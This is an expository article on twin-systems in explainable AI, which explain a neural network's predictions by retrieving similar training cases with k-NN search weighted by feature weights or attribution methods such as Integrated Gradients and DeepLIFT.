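# Twin-systems: explaining a neural network with a case-based reasoner that borrows its feature weights

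## What a twin-system is and what each half does

A twin-system is a pair of programs that work on the same data. A neural network makes predictions, and a case-based reasoner explains them by showing the user similar past examples. The name comes from *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019), a paper in explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems intelligible to people. Neural networks are often accurate, but it is hard to tell from the network itself why it gave a particular output. Kenny and Keane proposed leaving the network unchanged and using only a description of which features matter to it, so that a simpler system could choose which examples to show.

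### The two halves

A neural network turns a list of numbers into another, usually shorter, list. For a house the inputs might be its size, its location and its number of rooms. Between input and output lie one or more hidden layers, each made up of units that add up what reaches them and pass on a result. With a single hidden layer, the calculation is

$$h_j = g\Big(\sum_i u_{ij}\,x_i + b_j\Big), \qquad z_c = \sum_j w_{jc}\,h_j + b_c .$$

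Here $x_i$ is the value of input feature $i$, and $u_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from that feature to hidden unit $j$. The biases $b_j$ and $b_c$ are constants learned in training, as the weights are. The function $g$ is non-linear; a common choice leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. $h_j$ is the hidden unit's activation for this input. The output $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$, a raw score that another function converts into a probability. If the task is to predict a quantity such as a price, the last layer gives the number directly. Researchers also call a hidden layer a latent layer, and they often treat its activations as features.

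A house-price model with no hidden layer is easy to explain, because its weight for location is the amount that one more point of location adds to the predicted price of any house. In a network with hidden units that switch on and off as the inputs change, an extra room can raise the predicted price of one house a lot and hardly affect another. The network therefore has no ready-made list of feature weights, so one has to be estimated.

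Case-based reasoning is older and easier to follow. The system stores past problems with their solutions and handles a new problem by finding similar old ones. *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, a survey by Gates and Leake, gives the usual cycle as retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. A property valuer who works this way recalls a comparable sale, takes its price as a first estimate, adds something for the extra bedroom, and files the new sale once it has gone through. *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner* (Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt, 2008) points out that a partial match is enough to retrieve a case, whereas a rule needs an exact match before it applies.

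Kenny and Keane's reasoner stops after the first step: it retrieves cases and does not adapt them. Its case base is the network's own training data, each example with its label, and its method of retrieval is k-nearest-neighbour search (k-NN), which finds the $k$ stored cases closest to the new one, the query. The same search can also make predictions, by letting the $k$ neighbours vote on a class or by averaging their values. Everything turns on what "closest" means. A weighted distance between a query $q$ and a stored case $x$ with $n$ features can take the form

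$$d(q,x) = \sqrt{\sum_{f=1}^{n} |w_f|\,(q_f - x_f)^2}\,,$$

where $w_f$ is the feature weight, a number for how much feature $f$ counts. The absolute value means that only the size of the weight matters, and not whether the feature pushes the prediction up or down. If every weight equals one, this is ordinary straight-line distance.

### From a query to a retrieved house

Kenny and Keane illustrate the arrangement with house prices. A network has learned to predict prices accurately from past sales, and a user wants to know why it predicted a particular price for one house. The twin holds the same past sales. Kenny and Keane remark that a case-based system might weight location above floorspace, since location affects the price more. As an invented example, suppose each feature is scored from 0 to 10, and an analysis of the network gives location a weight of 0.7, floorspace 0.2 and rooms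 0.1.

| House | Location | Floorspace | Rooms | Price | Unweighted distance | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 8 | 5 | 5 | €400,000 (predicted) | – | – |
| A | 8 | 8 | 7 | €410,000 (sold) | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4 | €290,000 (sold) | 3.2 | 2.5 |

Without weights, the nearest case is B, a house of the same size in a worse area, whose price would only puzzle the user more. With the network's weights, the nearest case is A, which is bigger but in an equally good location. The twin retrieves A and explains the network's prediction of about €400,000 by showing the user that a house similar to theirs in the features that count sold for €410,000.

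According to *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019), a twin-system needs a reasonably accurate network, feature weights with high fidelity to what the network computes, neighbours whose relation to the query is not too complicated, and a user who knows the domain well enough to see that relation. A house with three features makes the last two conditions easy to meet. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025), a study of how to explain k-NN itself, warns that with many features the neighbours may be too complex for a person to interpret. Keane and Kenny's short companion paper, *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019), suggests showing only the five most predictive features when cases have thirty or more. That makes the case easier to read but hides part of what made it the nearest.

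### The five conditions, and what they shut out

Neural networks and case-based reasoners had worked together in various combinations since 1989, so Keane and Kenny needed a definition that would separate twins from the rest. Theirs has five conditions:

- Two techniques: the system combines a neural network with a case-based technique, notably k-NN, because it has to be both accurate and interpretable.
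- Separate modules: the two run independently, side by side.
- Common dataset: both work on the same data.
- Feature-weight mapping: some description of what the network has learned, typically its feature weights, goes into the retrieval step of the k-NN search.
- Division of labour: the network delivers the predictions, and the case-based reasoner explains them.

The last condition rules out pipelines, the most common relative of the twin-system. In a pipeline, the network extracts features or feature weights, and k-NN then uses them to make the prediction. A pipeline has the same parts as a twin-system and may even transfer weights in the same way, but the network is there to improve the k-NN prediction, so there is no network prediction for the cases to explain. Kenny and Keane give the example of a 1997 medical diagnosis system by Reategui and colleagues, in which a network generated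 hypotheses that directed the search for cases. Some systems for forecasting sea temperature, oil spills and red tides also fail this condition, because they alternate between a network and a case-based reasoner and take predictions from both. Networks with comparison to stored examples built into their architecture fail the requirement for separate modules.

Keane and Kenny went through 1,102 search results, read 90 papers in full, and found that only 34 of them, describing 21 distinct systems, met the definition of a twin-system. Most of the other papers they read described pipelines.

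Two years later, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) loosened the definition in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* and renamed the fourth condition "functionality mapping". The network may now pass the reasoner feature weights, feature importances or "predictive outcomes" (its predictions for given inputs), and the reasoner may use these to adapt cases as well as retrieve them. The change made room for new kinds of explanation, which the paper illustrates with a farmer whose system forecasts 23 tons of grass for the coming week. A factual explanation, the kind in the house example, cites a similar past week that yielded 22.5 tons. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would alter the forecast, such as doubling the fertiliser to yield 28 tons. A semi-factual explanation gives a change that would not alter it, for example that the yield would still be 23 tons even with twice the fertiliser.

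One of the counterfactual methods that now qualifies uses only the network's predictions and needs no access to its internals. It searches the case base for pairs of cases that differ in at most two features but have different outcomes, takes a pair close to the query, and changes the query in the same features. Keane and colleagues concede that an approach of this kind "will always be approximate". The wider 2021 definition also makes the term less informative, because a twin may now only record what the network outputs, without the estimate of what the network relies on that it included under the 2019 definition.

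### Transparency and justification

Research on case-based reasoning has long distinguished transparency, which means showing how a system reached its answer, from justification, which means showing why the answer is a good one. Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt drew this distinction in 2005, and Kofod-Petersen and colleagues illustrate it with CREEK, a case-based system that they tried out on hospital wards. CREEK matches the present situation on a ward to a stored one. For transparency, it displays the links between the two situations, such as a nurse who appears in both. For justification, it shows why a link is reasonable. For example, if one situation took place at 10:02 and the other at 10:40, it shows that it rates these times as 95 per cent similar, given the spread of times on record. Kofod-Petersen and colleagues add that justification is often more useful, because a bare trace of the reasoning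 may not be enough and can even do harm.

When k-NN makes the prediction itself, its neighbours both produce the answer and serve as evidence for it. In a twin-system, the network produces the answer and the neighbours are retrieved to explain it. If someone deleted house A from the case base after training, the explanation would change, because the twin would have to retrieve another house. The network's predicted price would stay the same, because the network doesn't use the case base when it predicts.

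Kenny and Keane acknowledged this in 2019, when they placed their approach "much closer to justification than transparency". They used a common label for it, post-hoc explanation by example, where post-hoc means that the explanation is produced for a model already trained. But at the end of their discussion of image examples, they also suggested that twins can potentially provide transparency. In 2021, Keane and colleagues went further, proposing that a network may be "abstracted in its entirety into a single proxy CBR system". They treat close agreement between the twin's predictions and the network's as credible evidence that the twin has captured how the network decides. Kenny's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Artificial Neural Networks With Post-Hoc Explanation-By-Example* (2022), criticizes other recent example-based methods for not abstracting the model's reasoning faithfully, and reports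 that twins have the highest fidelity of the methods compared.

House A is a good justification for the price if it is comparable and sold for about that much, whether or not the network used location. But it is a bad explanation of how the network arrived at the price if the network relied on floorspace, even if it reassures the buyer. Claiming that A explains the network's prediction therefore requires evidence about the network, which a persuasive example doesn't provide.

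### Can a case stand in for the network's reasoning?

Kenny and Keane's premise is that if one can compute a meaningful mapping from the opaque model to its interpretable twin, one can use the twin to understand the opaque model. For factual explanations, this means assuming that if a stored case is close to the query under weights taken from the network, the network treats both in the same way and for the same reasons.

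A network trained on images of handwritten digits classified a "6" as a "0", and its twin retrieved training images labelled "0" that look like a "6". Keane and Kenny conclude that the mistake was reasonable, given the odd zeros in the network's training data. The retrieved images show that such zeros exist and lie near the "6" under the network's weights, but not that they caused the mistake. Testing that would require removing the odd zeros, retraining the network, and checking whether it still misreads the "6".

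Work from outside the twin-system literature gives a reason to be careful here. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, study networks that choose among actions. They take the network's latent features for an input $x$, fit a linear model on top of them by least squares, and show that the fitted score for an action $a$ is a sum over the $n$ training cases,

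$$\text{score}(x,a) = r_1(a)\,\alpha_1(x) + r_2(a)\,\alpha_2(x) + \dots + r_n(a)\,\alpha_n(x).$$

Here $r_i(a)$ is the return that action $a$ has in case $i$, and $\alpha_i(x)$ depends on how $x$ relates to case $i$ in the latent features. This looks like case-based reasoning, and it formally resembles case-based decision theory, in which people weigh options by how they turned out in relevant past situations. But unlike relevance, the coefficients $\alpha_i(x)$ can be negative. When some of them are, the sum is still correct, but we can't interpret its terms as the relevance of past cases.

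Yan and colleagues separately ask whether the fitted model picks the same action as the network. They prove that it does whenever the fitted model's top action leads the runner-up by more than twice the largest gap between the fitted scores and the network's. A model built from cases can therefore match a network's decision even if its cases don't have the meaning of precedents. Their model is not a k-NN twin, but the same point applies to twins, if anything more strongly. A k-NN vote counts every retrieved case and no others, so a twin will always look like it is reasoning from precedent, whatever the network does.

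An alternative to a twin-system is a single system that is itself interpretable. Gates and Leake note strong arguments for building such systems instead of adding explanations to opaque ones, and they see an opportunity there for case-based reasoning, since a system that decides by its cases can show the cases it used. Kenny and Keane objected in 2019 that networks with built-in case comparison were hard to train, less accurate than standard ones, and needed extra settings, such as how many prototypes (typical examples used for comparison) to keep. A twin does not alter the network, so the network's accuracy stays the same.

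## Early ways of taking feature weights from a network

The weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the house example came from an imagined analysis of the network. Between 1999 and 2005, several groups developed ways to do that analysis, nearly all for networks with one hidden layer and a table of named input features. Some of these methods are global, meaning they compute one weight vector and use it for every query, while others are local and compute new weights for each query.

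### One weight vector for all queries

Starting in 1999, Chung-Kwan Shin, Sang Chan Park and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) built some of the first twin-systems, though not under that name. In *A Hybrid Approach of Neural Network and Memory Based learning*, Shin, Yun and colleagues (2000) took feature weights from a trained network, used them in k-NN to retrieve cases, and explained the prediction with those cases.

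One of their four weighting schemes, sensitivity, works by removing a feature and seeing how much the prediction moves. For each training case, the network makes its normal prediction, then a second one with feature $i$ set to zero and everything else unchanged. The score is the average relative change over the training set:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{L}\frac{|P^0 - P^i|}{P^0}.$$

Here $L$ is the training set, $n$ the number of cases in it, $P^0$ the normal prediction for a case and $P^i$ the prediction without feature $i$. Thimaporn Phetkaew gives the formula in this form in lecture slides on the paper, while Keane and Kenny describe it without the division by $P^0$. With the division, a change of €50,000 counts for more on a cheap house than on an expensive one, and the score becomes unstable if predictions are close to zero. Setting a feature to zero also has to be a sensible way of removing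 it. In the house example, a location score of zero means the worst location, not an unknown one, so sensitivity would measure how much more the house is predicted to be worth than the same house in the worst location.

The scores then replace $w_f$ in the k-NN distance from the previous section. For a categorical feature, such as the type of heating, the difference between two cases is 0 if their values match and 1 otherwise.

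The other three schemes read the weights off the network's connections. In the notation used earlier, with $u_{ij}$ for the connection from feature $i$ to hidden unit $j$ and $w_j$ for the connection from that unit to the output, the activity of a feature is

$$A_i = \sum_j u_{ij}^2\,w_j^2\,\mathrm{var}(h_j).$$

The formula includes the variance of the hidden unit's activation over the training data because a unit with the same activation for every case cannot help tell cases apart. Saliency drops this variance and keeps only the squared connection weights. Relevance replaces it with the variance of the weights entering the unit.

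Shin and colleagues tried the schemes on two artificial problems and on data about breast cancer, credit, sonar signals and car fuel consumption. According to Keane and Kenny, sensitivity and activity seemed to do best, though the ranking varied by dataset. Phetkaew adds in a review of the paper that the system's error rate stayed low as the number of irrelevant features grew, while the share of queries it left unanswered rose moderately.

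In a classification task, the system refused to answer unless k-NN and the network made the same prediction. The share of refusals is therefore one minus what Kenny and Keane later called agreement. In a regression task, where the output is a number, the system refused if the two predictions were too far apart and otherwise answered with their average. Averaging lets k-NN affect the prediction, which fits poorly with the division of labour in Keane and Kenny's definition, even though they count the group's systems as twins.

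Perturbation is a milder version of sensitivity. Instead of removing a feature, it shifts the feature up and down by a set amount and adds the two absolute changes in output. Averaged over the training set, this gives

$$W_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\delta_i(L_j,\sigma),$$

where $\delta_i(L_j,\sigma)$ is the summed change for training case $L_j$ and $\sigma$ is the size of the shift. In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane used a shift of 20 per cent, on the strength of earlier work that had found a range of about that size to be best. They wrote this formulation themselves in 2019. Perturbation was a popular way to rank the inputs of a network, but nobody had tried it in a twin.

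The third global scheme needs no data at all once the network is trained. Connection weights, which Kenny and Keane credit to a 2002 paper by Olden and Jackson, multiplies the two connections on each path from an input to an output and adds up the paths:

$$R_{ic} = \sum_j u_{ij}\,w_{jc}.$$

An older method by Garson (1991) is similar but uses absolute values. A feature may push the output up through one hidden unit and down through another. Those effects should cancel, but with absolute values they add up, as R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights* points out. The page credits the connection-weight formula to a later paper by Olden, Joy and Death.

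*An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) tested ways of ranking inputs on simulated data. Nobody knows the true importance of a variable in real data, so a comparison there can show only that methods differ. In a simulation, the experimenter sets the importance in advance, so each ranking can be checked against it. The connection weights method consistently did better than Garson's method. The sign of the total matters less in a twin, because the k-NN distance uses its absolute value, but positive and negative paths still cancel when the total is computed.

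Weights of this kind can also improve k-NN's predictions. In *Feature Weighting Using Neural Networks*, Zeng and Martinez derived weights from the strength of each feature's links in the network. These weights improved a nearest-neighbour classifier on 14 of 15 real tasks, and the weighted classifier beat the network on nine. This was a pipeline rather than a twin, since k-NN made the predictions, but it is independent evidence that connection strengths contain usable information about which features matter.

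### Why a single vector fails

Any global scheme assumes that a feature matters equally everywhere in the data. A small invented network makes the trouble with this visible. It predicts the price of a house, in thousands of euros, from location $x$ and floorspace $s$, both scored from 0 to 10. Three hidden units take the values $h_1=\max(0,2x)$, $h_2=\max(0,2x-10)$ and $h_3=\max(0,s)$, and the output is

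$$z = 200 + 10h_1 - 10h_2 + 10h_3 .$$

Each point of floorspace adds €10,000. Each point of location adds €20,000 up to a score of 5 and nothing after that, because from there on the second hidden unit cancels the first. Suppose the training set contains two houses, both with floorspace 5, one with location 2 and the other with location 8. If a 20 per cent shift means 20 per cent of the feature's own value, the three schemes give these weights:

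| Scheme | Location | Floorspace |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Perturbation | 8 | 20 |
| Connection weights | 0 | 10 |

The rows are on different scales, so weights can only be compared within a row. Sensitivity ranks location first, because a house with location 8 would lose €100,000 if its location score fell to zero. Perturbation ranks floorspace first, because small shifts in location don't change that house's price. Connection weights gives location a weight of zero, because its two paths add up to $2\times10-2\times10=0$ and the formula omits the bias that keeps the second unit inactive at low location scores.

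A better global scheme would not solve the problem. Suppose a query has location 8 and floorspace 5, and there are two stored houses, one with location 6 and floorspace 5 and the other with location 8 and floorspace 6. The network predicts the same price for the first house as for the query and €10,000 more for the second, so the first is the better match. Now suppose the query has location 3 and floorspace 5, the first stored house has location 1 and floorspace 5, and the second has location 3 and floorspace 6. The network predicts €40,000 less for the first house than for the query and €10,000 more for the second, so the second is the better match. In both cases, the first house differs from the query by two points of location and the second by one point of floorspace. A k-NN search with fixed weights will therefore choose the first house both times or the second both times, and one of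 those choices will be wrong.

Statisticians knew of this weakness in nearest-neighbour methods independently of any interest in explanation. They call the assumption behind it isotropy, meaning that distance counts the same in every direction and at every point. *Adaptive Metric Nearest Neighbor Classification*, by Domeniconi, Peng and Gunopulos, drops the assumption by estimating, around each query, how well each feature alone predicts the class probabilities there. Features that predict well get more weight, so the neighbourhood becomes narrow along them and long along the rest. The method made fewer errors than plain k-NN on all five real datasets tested, for example 9.1 per cent against 12.5 on sonar signals and 24.8 against 28.0 on types of glass. On a simulated problem in which every feature mattered equally everywhere, plain k-NN did better, with 18.1 per cent errors against 20.8.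 Local weights are estimated from few data points, so they add only noise where relevance does not vary.

The KAIST group also used local weights. In *MBNR*, Park, Im and colleagues (2004) trained a network to produce a set of feature weights for each case, and a k-NN search used those weights to make the prediction. Keane and Kenny report that this did markedly better than the global schemes, but they exclude it from the twin-systems because the network is trained to output weights rather than a price or a diagnosis, so there is no network prediction for the retrieved cases to explain. A bank with a trained credit network could not use the method to explain that network's decisions. It would have to train a different network just to produce weights for the search.

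### A straight line fitted around the query

Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, found a way to get local weights out of a network that somebody else had already trained. Working in Dublin, they treated the network as an oracle that will give a prediction for any input one cares to make up. Their procedure for a single query runs as follows:

1. Make artificial copies of the query, each with one feature altered. A numerical feature gets some random noise, and a category changes to another category.
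2. Ask the network for its prediction on each copy.
3. Fit a linear regression to the copies and their predictions, in which copies closer to the query count for more.
4. Use the size of each regression coefficient as that feature's weight in a k-NN search over the original training data.

The method uses the artificial copies only to find the feature weights, and the user sees a real case. It counts close copies more heavily because a network's output can be curved. Nugent and Cunningham's test network estimated blood alcohol from a person's body weight, gender, meal, units drunk and time spent drinking. Blood alcohol rises after drinking and then falls, so a line fitted to widely spread points can be a poor guide to the curve's slope at the query. Counting close copies more heavily brings the line close to the tangent at the query.

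In the invented house network, the method would give location a weight of 20 and floorspace a weight of 10 for a house with location 2. For a house with location 8, the weights would be 0 and 10. These weights give the right answer to both retrieval problems above. A query with location 4.5 is harder. If the copies' locations range from 2 to 7, they lie on both sides of the bend, and the fitted slope for location would be between 0 and 20, depending on how widely the copies are spread.

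In one example, the network predicted a blood-alcohol level of 26 for a 79 kg man who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes. The system retrieved a 70 kg man who had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a level of 21. It then used the linear model to produce a short text attributing the second man's lower level to the longer time and smaller amount. In another example, the two men differed only in weight, 85 kg against 80 kg, and the system attributed the lighter man's higher level to this difference.

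Nugent and Cunningham judged these explanations convincing, but the two are hard to reconcile. The same amount of alcohol gives a higher concentration in a lighter body, and the effect of weight grows with the amount drunk. Yet the system did not mention a difference of 9 kg between two men who had drunk nearly ten units, and did mention one of 5 kg between two who had drunk about half as much. The network may have learned the relationship badly, or the linear model may have described the network badly, and the user cannot tell which.

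Their third example, a man who had drunk nothing, is the best argument for local weights. Body weight and gender do not affect blood alcohol if there is no alcohol, and in the linear model only the amount drunk mattered. A global scheme would still have given weight to the other features. But with nearly all the weight on the amount, every stored person who drank nothing is almost equally close, so which of them the search returns is close to arbitrary.

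In 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which generalised a similar idea and became one of the best-known methods in explainable AI. Like Nugent and Cunningham's method, LIME perturbs a query, has the model label the results and fits a simple linear model to them. It works for any classifier because it needs only the classifier's outputs. It explains a prediction by listing the features with the largest weights, without retrieving a case. Kenny and Keane used LIME's code when they tested Nugent and Cunningham's method against their own. LIME perturbs features at random, whereas Nugent and Cunningham altered one at a time, so the score Kenny and Keane report for the "local linear model" is for a close variant of the 2005 system.

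Neither version comes with a theoretical reason for using regression coefficients as weights in a similarity measure. Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues raise this objection to Nugent and Cunningham's work in *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning*. A coefficient $\beta_f$ is a slope, so if two cases differ only in feature $f$, the linear model's predictions for them differ by $\beta_f(q_f-x_f)$. A squared distance based on predictions would therefore contain $\beta_f^2(q_f-x_f)^2$, but the distance in Kenny and Keane's tests contains $|\beta_f|(q_f-x_f)^2$.

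The difference matters when units change. Entering body weight in grams instead of kilograms makes the differences between people a thousand times larger and the slope a thousand times smaller. The first expression stays the same, but the second grows a thousandfold, so body weight would dominate the search only because of the unit. Putting all features on a common scale beforehand prevents this, though the choice of scale then affects which case is nearest.

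Olsson and colleagues do not use feature weights. They treat two cases as similar if the model would be the same whichever one was left out of the data. With a large case base, this means comparing the class probabilities that the model gives to the two cases. They report how many of the most similar past cases the model classified correctly, as a check on how far to trust it for the query. On data about faults in steel plates, they found queries for which the model gave a high probability although it had often been wrong on the most similar cases. This check is useful, but a measure built on output probabilities can treat two cases as alike when the model reached the same probability for quite different reasons, such as a small house in a good street and a large one in a bad street. A user who looks at both may not see what they have in common.

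The same Dublin group also questioned whether the nearest case is the right one to show. In *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham and Nugent (2009) argue that a system should choose cases for their usefulness as explanations. One proposal was to pick a case that lies between the query and the decision boundary. If a network judges a driver to be over the legal limit, the case of someone who drank less under the same conditions and was still over the limit supports that judgment better than the case of someone who drank the same amount.

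### Comparing hidden layers

A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, took a different route in 1999, at about the same time as the first work at KAIST. Rich Caruana and colleagues had a network that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. To explain a prediction they ran the new patient through the network, noted the activation of each hidden unit, did the same for all patients in the training data, and retrieved those with the most similar activations:

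$$d(q,x) = \sqrt{\sum_j \big(h_j(q)-h_j(x)\big)^2}\,.$$

This scheme extracts no feature weights. The network has already combined the features in its hidden layer, in a way that can vary from one region of the data to another, so the comparison is local without further work. It also takes little computation, since the activations of the stored cases need computing only once. Keane and Kenny note that Caruana and colleagues reported no detailed results on the method's performance and no user trials.

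The distance treats all hidden units alike, even though some may have almost no influence on the output. It can also mislead where units offset each other. In the invented house network, the first two hidden units have activations of (14, 4) for a house with location 7 and (18, 8) for one with location 9. The distance between them is 5.7, but the network gives both houses the same price. For houses with locations 1 and 3, the activations are (2, 0) and (6, 0). The distance is only 4, but the prices differ by €40,000. Olsson and colleagues say that comparing activations also lacks a clear theoretical basis.

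Weighting hidden units also makes the explanations less informative for users. A system that weights input features can show a doctor that it chose an earlier patient because of age and blood pressure, but one that weights hidden units can only show the patient, without the reasons for the choice. Keane and Kenny suspect that this lack of transparency is why few people took up the approach at the time.

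### A scattered literature

These lines of work were largely separate. Keane and Kenny traced them in the same survey that defined twin-systems. Between January and March 2019 they ran four keyword searches on Google Scholar and went through the papers that cited eight key articles. They screened the 1,102 results by title and abstract, which left 379, and chose 90 of those to read in full. The same papers kept turning up in different searches, which Keane and Kenny take as a sign that they had found most of the relevant work. They sorted the papers by their own definition of a twin-system, and a looser one would have included some of the pipelines.

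The Dublin group of the mid-2000s did not cite the KAIST group's work in Korea, and the LIME paper did not cite the Dublin group. Reviews of explainable AI commonly named Caruana's paper as the source of case-based explanation, although the KAIST group had compared several weighting schemes and Caruana's group had published no detailed results. In the 2010s Biswas and colleagues returned to the sensitivity measure. They turned the trained network into a graph of logical AND and OR relations, took the feature weights from the graph, and reported better results than with the older schemes.

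The idea returned in other forms with deep learning. By 2018 Papernot and McDaniel had run nearest-neighbour searches on the layers of deep networks, and other groups had built the comparison with stored examples into the network itself. Keane and Kenny left open whether the nearest-neighbour searches should count as twins. Meanwhile, methods such as DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had appeared. They divide a network's output among its input features, and researchers mostly used them to highlight the important pixels in an image.

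Hardly anyone in these two decades tested whether the cases helped people. Keane and Kenny report, under the heading "The Embarrassment of User Testing", that fewer than five of the papers they examined adequately tested with users whether cases make a model easier to interpret.

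## Weighting cases by their contributions to the network's output

In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane used attribution methods such as DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients to search a case base rather than to draw heatmaps of important pixels. Their method, Contributions Oriented Local Explanations (COLE), replaces every feature value in the query and the case base with that feature's contribution to the network's output, then runs an ordinary k-NN search on the contributions. The distance needs no weight vector because the contributions already include the weighting.

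### The linear case

Contributions are easiest to see in a model without hidden layers, whose output is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b .$$

The contribution of feature $i$ is $c_i = w_i x_i$, and the contributions plus the constant $b$ add up to the output. People who build linear models routinely inspect these products to debug predictions, according to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017).

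Ranking features by their contributions can give a quite different order from ranking them by their weights. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) describe a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The second investment matters far more by weight, but if someone has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first contributes \$105,000 to the predicted capital and the second only \$10,000.

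Kenny and Keane argue that the contribution vector is a better basis for finding explanatory cases than the feature values or the weights alone, because it is closer to how the model reaches its output. For a linear model, the distance between two contribution vectors is

$$d(q,x) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i q_i - w_i x_i)^2} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^2\,(q_i - x_i)^2}\,.$$

A second investor with \$1,000 more in the first investment is at a distance of 1,050, and one with \$1,000 more in the second is at a distance of 10,000. These distances equal the differences in predicted capital. The formula contains the squared slope that was missing from the distance used with the local linear model, so changing the units no longer affects the search.

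COLE is a global scheme in a linear model, since every case has the same weights. It becomes local when the effect of a feature varies across the data, as it does in a network with hidden layers.

### Three ways to estimate contributions

A network with hidden layers has no single weight to multiply each feature by, so Kenny and Keane tried three attribution methods that estimate the contributions directly.

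Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts with the network's score and hands it back layer by layer. A unit $j$ that holds a share $R_j$ of the score divides it among the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each one fed in:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j .$$

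Each unit adds up the shares it receives from the layer above and passes the sum to the layer below, until the score reaches the input features. The total should stay the same from layer to layer, but the biases $b_j$ absorb part of it or add to it. If $z_j$ is close to zero, the ratio becomes very large. Epsilon-LRP, the version Kenny and Keane used, prevents this by adding a small constant that moves the denominator away from zero.

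Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ in which nothing is present, such as a black image. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, averages the gradient of the output $F$ along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$c_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

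The contributions add up exactly to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum, which takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input.

DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, first run the network on a reference input and record the activation of every unit. For the actual input, they divide each unit's change in output from the reference by its change in input. The resulting multiplier is a slope measured over a whole step instead of at a point. Multipliers combine through the layers as derivatives do, and a feature's contribution is its difference from the reference times its combined multiplier. These contributions also add up to the difference between the output and the reference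 output.

The invented house network from the previous section shows how the methods differ. Its price, in thousands of euros, rises by 20 for each point of location up to a score of 5 and then stays flat, and it rises by 10 for each point of floorspace. With all-zero references and floorspace 5, floorspace contributes 50 under every method. The contribution of location is as follows:

| Location | Predicted price | LRP | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
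|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 340 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 5.5 | 350 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 350 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

With Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, the distance between any two of these houses equals the difference in their prices. Either method retrieves the correct houses in the two problems where fixed weights failed, and for the query at location 4.5, which the local linear model could not handle reliably.

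With LRP, a house in the worst location has the same contributions as one with a location score of 8, so the search would treat them as a perfect match even though their prices differ by €100,000. This happens because epsilon-LRP equals the gradient at the input times the input when the hidden units are ReLUs, which keep positive sums and set negative ones to zero, as Ancona and colleagues prove. Wherever the price has stopped rising with location, the gradient with respect to location is zero, and so is the contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues call this the saturation problem. The jump from 90 to 0 between locations 4.5 and 5.5 is a related fault, since the gradient changes abruptly where a unit switches on.

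All the networks in Kenny and Keane's first experiment had ReLU hidden layers, so their LRP variant was in effect gradient times input. How much this matters depends on the data. When Shrikumar and colleagues erased pixels to turn one handwritten digit into another, Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and they inferred that saturation and abrupt switching are uncommon in such images.

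The same flat region also causes a problem for the local linear model. For a query at location 8, the model gives location a weight of zero and applies that weight to every stored house. A house at location 1 with the same floorspace is therefore at distance zero from the query, though it costs €80,000 less. COLE computes each stored house's contributions at that house's own position, and with Integrated Gradients the distance is 80.

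### Where the estimates are open to dispute

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agree exactly in the house network because each hidden unit has only one input. In larger networks, DeepLIFT only approximates Integrated Gradients. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods' results were very highly correlated on image and text networks, except where a network multiplies signals together, as the gates in some recurrent networks do. In those networks, DeepLIFT's contributions no longer add up properly, and Ancona and colleagues advise against using it.

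Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT and LRP can give different attributions for the same input when two networks compute the same function with different internal wiring. In a twin-system, two networks with identical predictions for every possible house could therefore retrieve different houses as explanations. Integrated Gradients avoids this when it attributes to the inputs, because it uses only gradients of the overall function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others found counterexamples to the original claims that Integrated Gradients is the only method with the desired properties, and offers four new sets of axioms that it alone satisfies.

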